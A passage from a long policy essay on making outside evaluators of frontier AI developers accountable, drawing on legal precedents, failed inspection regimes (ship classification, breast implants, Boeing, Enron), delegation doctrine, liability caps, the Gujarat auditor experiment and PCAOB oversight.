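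Ryan prefers a universal system but acknowledges that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and abandoned a decade of negotiations. His response is that governments should start designing AI verification early. That may be right for the 2030s, but it offers little protection against a model that a company plans to release next month.

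A coalition could begin sooner if it gave outsiders more than a promise of future membership. It could, for instance, let any government whose residents suffered harm request the inspection reports and question the inspectors. Outsiders would still have no vote, but they would have a forum. The UN's existing Global Dialogue on AI Governance does not give them one if a forum must be able to impose consequences.

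### Applying the lessons of authorised force

Amodei compares frontier AI with aircraft and nuclear weapons, Ryan draws on nuclear safeguards, and the IPS Journal article cites bodies that fight bribery and money laundering. None of them compares AI oversight with the Security Council's authorisations of force, so that comparison has no established literature behind it, and each lesson drawn from it needs to be tested separately.

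A precise purpose would help. A mandate to "oversee frontier AI" could be stretched as far as the mandate to restore peace and security in the area around Iraq. A better mandate would specify the harm and when to check for it, such as testing before release whether a model can help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Explicit prohibitions would also work for AI. A breach of a ban on passing training methods to anyone else would be as easy to recognise as a breach of the ban on an occupation force in Libya. But the abilities of AI models change every few months, whereas the mandate to free Kuwait could rely on a fixed border. An AI mandate should therefore specify the harm and let technical staff update the tests.

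End dates need more adjustment. Soldiers have to stop when a mandate to use force expires, which is often the cautious outcome, but when an inspection mandate expires, the models keep running without inspections. A developer that disliked its inspectors could wait for the mandate to expire. Coalition members could remove that advantage by permitting a model's release only while an inspection mandate is in force. The developer and its home government would then want the mandate renewed, and the other members could bargain over the terms.

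A renewal deadline does not guarantee a careful review, however. FATF had fixed terms for 30 years, and its members renewed its mandate each time before making it open-ended in 2019. If a coalition decided by consensus, an open-ended mandate would recreate the reverse veto, because one satisfied member could keep a bad arrangement in place.

An AI coalition would need to tie its reports to upcoming decisions, as the UN Security Council did in Bosnia. Agreement on what to report may be achievable. Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked the Council in September for better systems of incident reporting, according to Xinhua. Reports every six months, like those from the Board of Peace, would be too infrequent because a developer could train and release a new model between them. If the reports went only to member governments, the harmed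 outsiders would be no better informed than before.

Shared responsibility is harder to transfer to AI oversight. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example is in a country outside the coalition. One member's institute tested the model, another member hosts the developer and could have stopped the release, and both approved a report that missed the danger. Shared attribution could make both governments answer for the approval, instead of letting each blame the other. But the governments failed to prevent someone else's attack, whereas a soldier who fires a shot causes the harm directly, and international law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as its home state's. The patients would also have trouble suing foreign governments, which courts usually protect from claims over official acts. They would have a better chance of compensation if the coalition's founding agreement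 set up a fund and specified which members paid into it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a state that wants to use force, a coalition doesn't need the Council's permission to inspect a company that consents, or one that a government already regulates, so the Council has no comparable bargaining power over it. That would change if the coalition went beyond inspection, for example by restricting adversaries' access to chips, as Amodei proposes. This would put pressure on countries that never agreed to the coalition's rules, and they would have good reason to demand that somebody outside the coalition review the restrictions.

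In 1991, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's government. Later that year, the Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

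An AI coalition would face the same suspicion, with an added commercial motive. Many military plans lose their value after the battle, but a developer's training methods might be worth billions, and it would fear that inspectors could pass them to companies in the countries that sent them. Independent staff would ease that fear, but their salaries would have to compete with what developers pay.

The two kinds of coalition also differ in their members' interests. When the Council authorises force, the coalition usually acts against somebody its members oppose. In AI oversight, a government would often be inspecting companies whose success it wants. Bessent argued in November that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who believes that has a reason to go easy on an American lab, and perhaps to be especially strict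 with a foreign one.

An AI coalition could partly protect its reviews from interference by copying the OECD's working group on bribery. The group adopts its assessments by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block the report, as the IPS Journal article explains. In 2008, the group published a harsh assessment of Britain, which had dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms deals with Saudi Arabia. Britain passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010, though the group was only one source of pressure. The rule would work less well if two members hosted large developers and agreed to protect each other.

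Companies that oversee one another face a similar temptation. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of an American fire-safety association with new members to vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the manufacturers were not immune from competition law merely because the association's standards influenced legislation. AI developers could likewise write a safety standard that suited their own models and kept out a smaller competitor.

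An agreement to slow development would carry even more legal risk, because competitors would be promising one another to delay their products. American courts may not accept safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument. Developers could still slow down independently, or ask Congress to impose the same limits on everyone.

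One way to authorise such a coalition in the United States is through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies after finding a possible direct threat to national defence. Companies that follow the agreement get a defence against competition claims. The Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Officials monitor how the companies carry out the agreement, which lapses after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

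An AI agreement on those terms would have a stated purpose, an end date and an overseer outside the group, which none of the coalitions in the table has. But it would protect companies only from American law, so European authorities could still object. It would also give Chinese developers no reason to slow down.

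## What changes when the delegate is a private company and not a state?

The Security Council usually authorises states or alliances of states, but most of the organisations that check AI developers are private. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, while Accenture and Irregular are businesses.

A state that accepts a mandate already has treaty duties, and they still bind it if the mission goes wrong. Its courts may hear claims, its parliament can question ministers, and it can use tax revenue to pay a judgment. In April 2002, the Dutch government resigned after an official inquiry criticised its role in the events at Srebrenica, though no court had ordered it to.

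A company's duties come mostly from its contract and from the general law of the places where it operates. Its managers answer to its owners, who may not mind a lenient inspection that keeps a client happy. The owners have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested. If a victim wins a judgment larger than the company's assets and insurance, the victim may never collect the rest. The company can also decline to renew its contract, be sold or become insolvent. A nonprofit has no shareholders to please, but it often has less money than a business and depends on donors.

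In other ways, a company is easier to hold to account than a state. It has no immunity of its own, so the people it harms can usually sue it. Regulators can fine it. Its client can also dismiss it without its consent, whereas the United States can veto a Security Council resolution that would end an American mandate.

The threat of dismissal is weaker when few organisations can do the work. The three organisations that turned to METR after the incidents of summer 2026 would have trouble finding a replacement with as much experience.

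### When does a company's act count as the state's?

If the company cannot pay, an injured person may want the state that used it to be held responsible. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out when this is possible. By default, a private company's conduct is not attributed to the state.

Article 5 makes an exception for a company that a state's law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", as long as the company is acting in that capacity. The Commission's examples include security firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even if the company exceeds its powers or disobeys instructions. So if a guard at a privately run prison beats an inmate, the beating can count as the state's act. The state isn't responsible for the firm's ordinary business, such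 as the sale of a faulty burglar alarm.

Article 8 covers a company that has no legal powers but in fact acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. But it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because there was no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they committed them. Merely supervising a contractor would therefore probably not count as control.

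The articles do not define governmental authority. The Commission's commentary suggests looking at what the powers are, how the entity received them, what they are for, and how accountable the entity is to the government for using them. METR's work inside Anthropic would not count as governmental authority, because it rests on a contract between two private organisations. A verifier under the proposed FRONTIER Act is a harder case. It would hold a federal licence and apply a legal standard, which suggests governmental authority, but it could not order a developer to do anything. A court might well treat its report as technical advice. The United States would then be responsible only for its own conduct, such as licensing an incompetent verifier or ignoring a warning.

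Attribution alone would not be enough to win the case, because the state must also have breached an obligation under international law. A patient suing in a domestic court would generally have to rely on that country's law instead.

### Military contractors

Governments have the most experience with these questions in war zones. In 2008, 17 states endorsed the Montreux Document, an initiative of Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross on private military companies. It sets out the existing duties of states that hire these companies, states where they operate and states where they are based, and adds more than 70 recommended practices. Under the Document, a state that hires a company keeps its own obligations, though hiring alone does not make it responsible for everything the company does. The Document is not binding and does not create a court or a fund for victims.

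The need for it had become clear the year before, on 16 September 2007, when guards from Blackwater, an American company that protected US diplomats, opened fire on traffic in Baghdad's Nisour Square. American prosecutors counted 14 dead, and Iraq counted 17. Iraq could not try the guards because an order from the American-led occupation authority, still in force, protected contractors from Iraqi law.

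An American judge dismissed the first indictment in 2009 because prosecutors had used statements that the State Department had compelled the guards to give. An appeals court revived the case, and in 2014 a jury convicted one guard of murder and three of manslaughter. After more appeals and a retrial, the guard convicted of murder was serving a life sentence and the others were serving between 12 and 15 years. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

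Blackwater itself never stood trial for the killings. It settled lawsuits by victims and their families on undisclosed terms. Iraq refused it a licence, the State Department did not renew its main contract there, and the company changed its name twice. In one sense the system worked, because the client replaced the company, which is hard to do with an allied army. But the guards served only part of their sentences, and the terms of the settlements stayed private. (The pardons say little about companies in particular, since a president can pardon soldiers too.)

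The lawsuit over Abu Ghraib prison went further before it collapsed. The US government had hired CACI, a Virginia contractor, to provide interrogators at the prison, where American soldiers abused Iraqi detainees in 2003 and 2004. Three former detainees sued, claiming that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners for questioning, though not that the interrogators had beaten them, according to Fortune (2024). CACI blamed the military police, but a 2004 Army investigation had found that CACI employees took part in the abuse and encouraged it, as Common Dreams' *'Correct This Injustice'* recounts.

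The detainees filed the case in 2008, and it survived more than 20 motions to dismiss, according to *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them. Two of their 20 original claims remained by the time of the trial, Just Security reports. The first jury could not agree on a verdict. In November 2024, a second jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million.

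An appeal court upheld the verdict in March 2026 by two votes to one, in a ruling that lasted five months. Chambers and Partners took the decision as a warning to contractors that they do not automatically share the government's immunity and must prove that the government specifically authorised what they did.

The claims depended on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts for certain violations of international law. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new rights to sue under this statute for modern human rights abuses. It did not rule out claims that correspond to three offences familiar in the 18th century, including piracy. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports that the detainees then argued that CACI had behaved like a pirate,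 because it had pursued profit through cruelty, without a sovereign's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign sovereign. On 28 August, the appeal court rejected the argument, reversed its own decision and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

The detainees have since asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict. Because the dismissal was without prejudice, they could in principle also sue again, but they would have to do so under a different law, more than 20 years after the abuse.

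The detainees lost because they no longer had a right to sue. Neither *Cisco* nor the August ruling cleared CACI of the conduct or held that contractors share the government's immunity. Until those rulings, CACI had been easier to sue than the government that hired it, because Congress has not allowed claims against the United States for injuries that arise in a foreign country. The reverse was true in criminal law, where courts martial convicted 11 soldiers over Abu Ghraib but prosecutors never charged anyone from CACI.

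A foreign patient harmed by an American AI model who brought a claim under international law would now face the same obstacle as the detainees. An ordinary negligence claim would be more promising, though the patient would first have to persuade a court to hear it.

### Four inspectors that failed

Unlike soldiers and interrogators, AI evaluators do not use force. Their work is much closer to that of private firms that check ships, medical devices, aircraft and company accounts.

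Many countries let private companies called classification societies inspect the ships that fly their flags. The Italian society RINA had certified the *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker, on Malta's behalf. In December 1999, the corroded ship broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. French courts found that RINA had been careless in renewing the ship's certificate. They rejected its attempt to rely on Malta's immunity, fined it €175,000 and held it liable, jointly with the oil company Total and the people who owned and managed the ship, for about €200 million in damages. Total had paid about €170 million by then, so the victims did not have to depend on RINA for compensation.

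In 2006, a Panamanian-flagged ferry that RINA had certified sank in the Red Sea, and more than 1,000 people died. Survivors and relatives sued RINA in Genoa, and it again claimed immunity. In *LG v Rina* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a private inspector cannot claim a state's immunity for this work unless it exercises public powers. The court suggested that RINA had not, since it checked ships for a fee against standards that others had written. The ruling allowed the claim to proceed without deciding whether RINA had been negligent.

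An AI evaluator that applies a government's tests would be in much the same position as RINA, and probably could not claim immunity in a European court either. But treating an inspector's work as routine technical checking has a drawback for victims, because the more routine the work looks, the harder it is to argue under Article 5 that the state is responsible for it.

When patients sued over faulty breast implants, the inspector's liability depended on the country. EU law required implant makers to hire an approved private inspector, and the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which checked its quality system from 1997. For much of that time, PIP filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. By the time French officials uncovered the fraud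 in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. PIP soon went into liquidation.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, which had inspected the manufacturer of her breast implants. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an inspector had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the manufacturer's business records. But an inspector with evidence of a possible problem had to do everything necessary to find out whether its certification could stand. The court left it to each country's law to decide whether patients could claim damages, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany.

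French patients did better in court. In 2017 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to make provisional payments of €3,000 each to 20,000 women, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent. TÜV has always said, correctly, that PIP deceived it too, but the French rulings reflect the view that an inspector should be harder to deceive.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers such as Boeing nominate their own employees to certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and later gave it more power. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An international panel concluded that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess Boeing's work independently. A congressional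 investigation cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, including $500 million for the victims' families and $1.77 billion for airlines. It also settled most of the families' lawsuits. Few AI evaluators could pay even a small fraction of these amounts.

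Stein and colleagues describe public bodies as heavily involved in aviation audits, from developing them to collecting and judging the evidence. The 737 MAX case shows that a regulator can be involved at every stage and still depend on the manufacturer to tell it what matters. OpenAI's evaluators face a similar difficulty if the company chooses which employees they may speak to.

American law requires listed companies to have independent accountants audit their financial statements. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, which gave Andersen more reason than most auditors to keep its client happy. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts in outside partnerships, and its staff shredded documents as the investigation advanced.

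Enron collapsed in December 2001. A jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice the following June, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all of its 85,000 staff. Investors recovered more than $7 billion, mostly from banks that had dealt with Enron. Only about $100 million came from Andersen and its international affiliates.

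Andersen received the harshest punishment of the four, but the punishment did little for the victims. Most of the Andersen employees who lost their jobs had never worked on the Enron account. Andersen's clients moved to the remaining big firms, which left companies with fewer auditors to choose from.

In the PIP and Enron cases, the inspected companies were insolvent, so victims had more reason to pursue the inspectors. The largest AI developers are unlikely to go bankrupt over one lawsuit, but a smaller one could, and its evaluator might then be the only defendant left.

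### How much power can a government hand over?

Constitutional law limits what a private inspector may do on the government's behalf. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, with the agreement of miners' representatives, set working hours and wages for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because those given the power could use it against their competitors.

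The Court has been more willing to accept private bodies that only advise. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private administrator prepares the financial projections used to set each company's contribution, but the Federal Communications Commission can revise them before they take effect. The Court upheld the arrangement because it found that the administrator makes no policy and the agency remains in charge.

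Horse racing has produced the hardest recent cases. In 2020, Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it disagreed with the policy. When HISA made rules about horseshoes, the FTC told objectors that it could not question HISA's judgment. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Congress then let the FTC change HISA's rules, and all three appeal courts that considered the amended law accepted that part of it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

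The courts still disagree about enforcement. In June 2025, the Supreme Court told the same three courts to reconsider their rulings in light of *Consumers' Research* (HISA, 2025). The Fifth Circuit stood by its ruling in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026), holding that HISA could not lawfully investigate, search, fine and sue people without the FTC's approval. The FTC can review a penalty, but only after the investigators have done their search. The opinion compares HISA to a club of car enthusiasts that a city allows to stop and ticket speeding drivers, and says the club would be enforcing the law even if the mayor reviewed the fines.

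One of the court's examples is a vet who forgot to remove two buckets of a newly banned substance from his trailer. HISA's investigators found them two weeks after the ban took effect, and he received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. A judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review the case.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, disagrees. It reasons that the FTC could use its power over HISA's rules to control enforcement too, for instance by forbidding overbroad subpoenas. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* quotes the court's general principle that a private body may "aid" an agency that keeps authority over how the law works in practice. Duncan replies that an agency cannot rewrite a division of powers that Congress put in the statute. The Sixth Circuit has the stronger argument about the FTC's potential control over enforcement, but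 the vet's case depended on what the FTC had done.

In May 2026, Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter (*Oklahoma v. United States*, 2026, docket). The Fifth Circuit has put its own ruling on hold in the meantime.

The table compares these private bodies with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, and with the verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would create.

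| | Telecoms fund administrator | FINRA | HISA | FRONTIER Act verifier (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Prepares financial projections | Writes and enforces rules for brokers | Writes and enforces rules for racing | Assesses a developer's safety practices and reports |
| Who has the last word? | The agency, before anything takes effect | The agency can change rules and enforce them itself | The agency on rules; it can review penalties only afterwards and has no role in lawsuits | The Secretary of Commerce decides whether to restrict a model |
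| Can the agency remove it? | It appoints the board | Yes, and it can remove directors for cause | No | Yes, by revoking its licence |
| What have courts decided? | Upheld in 2025 | Upheld, mainly over its rules | Rules upheld; courts split on enforcement | Nothing yet |

The European Union's limits are older and in some respects stricter. *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) concerned two private bodies that ran a scheme to even out the price of imported scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that a European institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can review against objective criteria, and not wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The delegate must also meet the duties that the institution would have had, such as giving reasons.

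The court was more permissive in 2014, when the United Kingdom challenged the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall). The power involved some discretion, but the court upheld it because the law set conditions for its use and judges could review it. The court also stressed that the authority was a public EU body, unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, so a private AI auditor could not count on being allowed the same discretion.

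No court has applied any of these decisions to an AI auditor, so we can only infer what they would mean for one. An auditor that tests a model and reports to an agency seems legally safe in both the US and the EU, as long as the agency makes the decision. This describes the experts whom the European Commission can appoint under Article 92 of the AI Act. It also describes the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, though the bill's vague test of acceptable risk leaves much to their judgment. If the Secretary of Commerce routinely adopted their verdicts without examining them, a court might ask whether the verifiers were really making the decisions.

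An auditor that could, on its own, fine a developer, search its offices or block a release would probably fail the Fifth Circuit's test, and *Meroni* too if its discretion were wide. A body run by several developers that set binding safety rules for their rivals would closely resemble the coal producers in *Carter Coal*.

The private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose would also be vulnerable, because they would write the detailed rules themselves. The original version of the horse-racing law failed because the agency could not overrule the private body's policy choices. Congress might therefore have to give an agency the power to rewrite the private regulators' rules. Hadfield and Clark could answer that a developer who can choose among several regulators depends less on any one of them than a horse owner does on HISA. The distinction is fair, but the public would still have no official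 to blame for a bad rule.

The state laws raise fewer of these problems. An Illinois auditor examines the developer that hired it and has no power to punish anyone. The federal limits on what Congress may delegate do not bind the states in the same way, although state constitutions set their own limits.

These limits help accountability more than they hinder it, because they make a public official responsible for the final decision. They don't determine who pays if the official relied on a careless report.

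### Should evaluators pay for careless work?

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR are much smaller than RINA, TÜV Rheinland and Andersen, which had thousands of staff. Damages for a few serious injuries could exceed everything these nonprofits own. They also depend on the developer for models, records and interviews.

One argument for making evaluators liable is that if they miss a danger, most of the harm falls on people outside the contract. The evaluator loses some of its reputation, and only if somebody discovers the mistake. Liability for negligence would give it a financial reason to consider those people too. Liability might also strengthen the evaluator's bargaining position. An evaluator could tell a developer that its insurer would not cover a favourable report written without the monitoring logs, and the developer would have to hand over the logs or explain why it had no report.

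In 1986, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman made a version of this argument about accountants, lawyers and other "gatekeepers", who can prevent misconduct by refusing to support it.

Accounting provides some evidence that liability makes evaluators more careful. American auditors face stricter liability for the accounts a company publishes when it first sells shares than for its later annual accounts. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) found that the accounts were more conservative under the stricter rules and that auditors charged more. This is consistent with the threat of lawsuits making auditors work harder, though companies and auditors may also take more care over a first share sale for other reasons. Courts can also use detailed professional standards to recognise bad auditing, and AI evaluators mostly lack such standards. Even in accounting, liability did not stop Andersen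 from approving Enron's misleading accounts while its partners were earning a million dollars a week from the company.

Evaluators would reply that liability would force them to stop evaluating. One that charges no fee would be taking on an open-ended risk for nothing. An insurer would struggle to price that risk, because no evaluator has yet lost such a case. Evaluators that continued might qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could rely on them. Those most likely to continue would be big consultancies such as Accenture, which can afford lawyers but also have the most business with developers. Liability could therefore drive out the more independent evaluators first.

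Experience with medical devices gives this reply some support. After the PIP scandal, the EU made it harder for inspectors to win and keep approval. Far fewer inspectors qualified, manufacturers had to wait for certificates, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines to prevent device shortages. Stricter approval and a heavier workload, rather than lawsuits, caused most of these problems, but the case still shows that governments can lose inspectors quickly and take years to replace them.

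Liability also does little to deter an organisation that can't pay the damages. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Somebody who can pay only $1 million has no more reason to fear a judgment for $100 million than one for $1 million, and so may take too little care. Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, because victims can collect from the insurer, and the insurer has a reason to check the evaluator's methods before selling a policy. The EU now requires inspectors of medical devices to carry liability insurance.

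The evaluators' worries are a better argument for limiting liability than for the near-immunity in the FRONTIER Act. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so an evaluator that did competent work with the access it had should not lose a lawsuit merely because it missed something. A jury might still judge too harshly in hindsight, but a cap on damages would keep one verdict from bankrupting the evaluator. The developer, which built the model and profits from it, could remain liable for damages above the cap.

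The EU already uses a cap of this kind for ship inspectors. If a court orders a member state to compensate the victims of an accident, the state can recover money from the classification society that inspected the ship on its behalf. The state may cap the amount the society owes it for a death or injury caused by ordinary negligence, but the cap must be at least €4 million. No cap applies if the society was grossly negligent or acted wilfully.

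If a government adopted this rule for AI and accepted liability for its auditors' mistakes, the patients in the hospital case could claim from the government even if the evaluator were insolvent. Taxpayers would cover any shortfall, which would give the government a strong reason to check its auditors' work.

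## Which safeguards make outside inspectors more truthful and more answerable?

Liability applies only after harm has occurred, and it works only against an evaluator that can pay. Other safeguards are meant to make reports truthful before any harm occurs. The best evidence that they can work comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat has made heavily polluting plants hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), but auditing a textile plant properly cost about 40,000. Some auditors presumably took no samples.

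Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They changed the rules for about half of the plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

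The other plants went on hiring their own auditors, who often falsified readings. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

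The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), though capping a few extreme readings lowers the estimate to 0.14 or less. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which usually threatened to close plants or cut off their power when they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for small breaches. A truthful report changed a plant's behaviour when a serious penalty was likely.

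The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one alone. The changes probably depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep lying, and if plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

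Gujarat already certified auditors, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Lying was still widespread while the plants chose and paid their auditors. Several proposals for AI rely on much the same safeguards.

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate its benefits at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, with plants paying a fixed price, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL, a research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, does not measure how honest the auditors have been since.

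Repeat checks would be harder to use in AI, because two competent teams may get different behaviour out of the same model, whereas two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar readings. A mismatch would not prove that either team had lied, but it would still be a reason to ask questions.

### Who inspects the inspectors?

In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It reviews a sample of each firm's audits, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for the rest, and publishes the results. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

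*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not because their governments refused to let its inspectors in. The two groups looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated their reported earnings less. The improvement appeared even in countries that had their own audit regulator.

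One public measure of audit quality, whether the auditor warns that the client may not survive, may be misleading. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, compared public measures with the deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors had found in individual audits. Several measures were consistent with the inspectors' findings, but audits that included the warning tended to have more deficiencies. Some auditors may issue it to protect themselves when they haven't done enough work.

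Investors seem to have trusted company accounts more once inspections began. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used the fact that the new regime reached companies at different times, and found that share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news after public oversight had started. This is evidence that investors had more confidence in the accounts, and only indirect evidence that the accounts were more accurate.

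The inspection reports themselves are a less reliable guide to which auditors are good. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that reports of serious deficiencies were associated with worse audits among the smaller firms, which the board inspects every three years. For firms inspected annually, the results conflicted. Part of the reason may be that inspectors mostly judge how an audit was done. In the sample in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, inspectors faulted auditors for testing badly or misjudging how serious a known weakness was, but no deficiency showed that an auditor had missed or failed to report an existing weakness. This kind of inspection would suit AI because an inspector could mark down a careless evaluator without waiting for a catastrophe.

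A body that inspects auditors can itself become too lenient. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits it inspected in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Meanwhile, the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members, slashed its budget and required it to cut staff. The article suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings the inspectors had proposed. It acknowledges that this is speculation, since the law keeps that part of the process secret, and that the firms may have improved. But the board's staff produced a study explaining the smaller improvement in 2024, and no such study accompanied the 2025 results.

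In the United States, the separation of powers makes it hard to protect an inspector by giving its board members secure terms. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the rules that had shielded the PCAOB's members from dismissal, because those rules left the president with too little control over the board. An AI version of the PCAOB would have the same weakness, since public officials could weaken it with the same power that makes it answerable to them.

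### How much confidence can an audit give?

In the hospital case, the public took a three-week test as proof that a model was safe. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

- AAL-1 matches the best practice of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one particular system.
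- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company.
- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted and examines the company's relevant systems and decision-making much more fully.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, and want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research to make them feasible.

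METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems to be approaching AAL-2, since it covers the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's four pilots look closer to AAL-1, because each is limited to a narrow question. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, whereas an AAL-4 auditor could have verified that itself.

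An assurance level describes how confident an auditor is in its conclusion, so an audit at a high level could still find that a model is dangerous. The level does not make anyone answer for the result, but it would give a forum a standard for judging the auditor. For example, the forum could ask an evaluator to justify claiming AAL-2 after reading only what the company sent.

### What does an evaluator need?

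Developers and evaluators argue mostly about access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. They simulated three kinds of audit by training small neural networks to act as the auditor.

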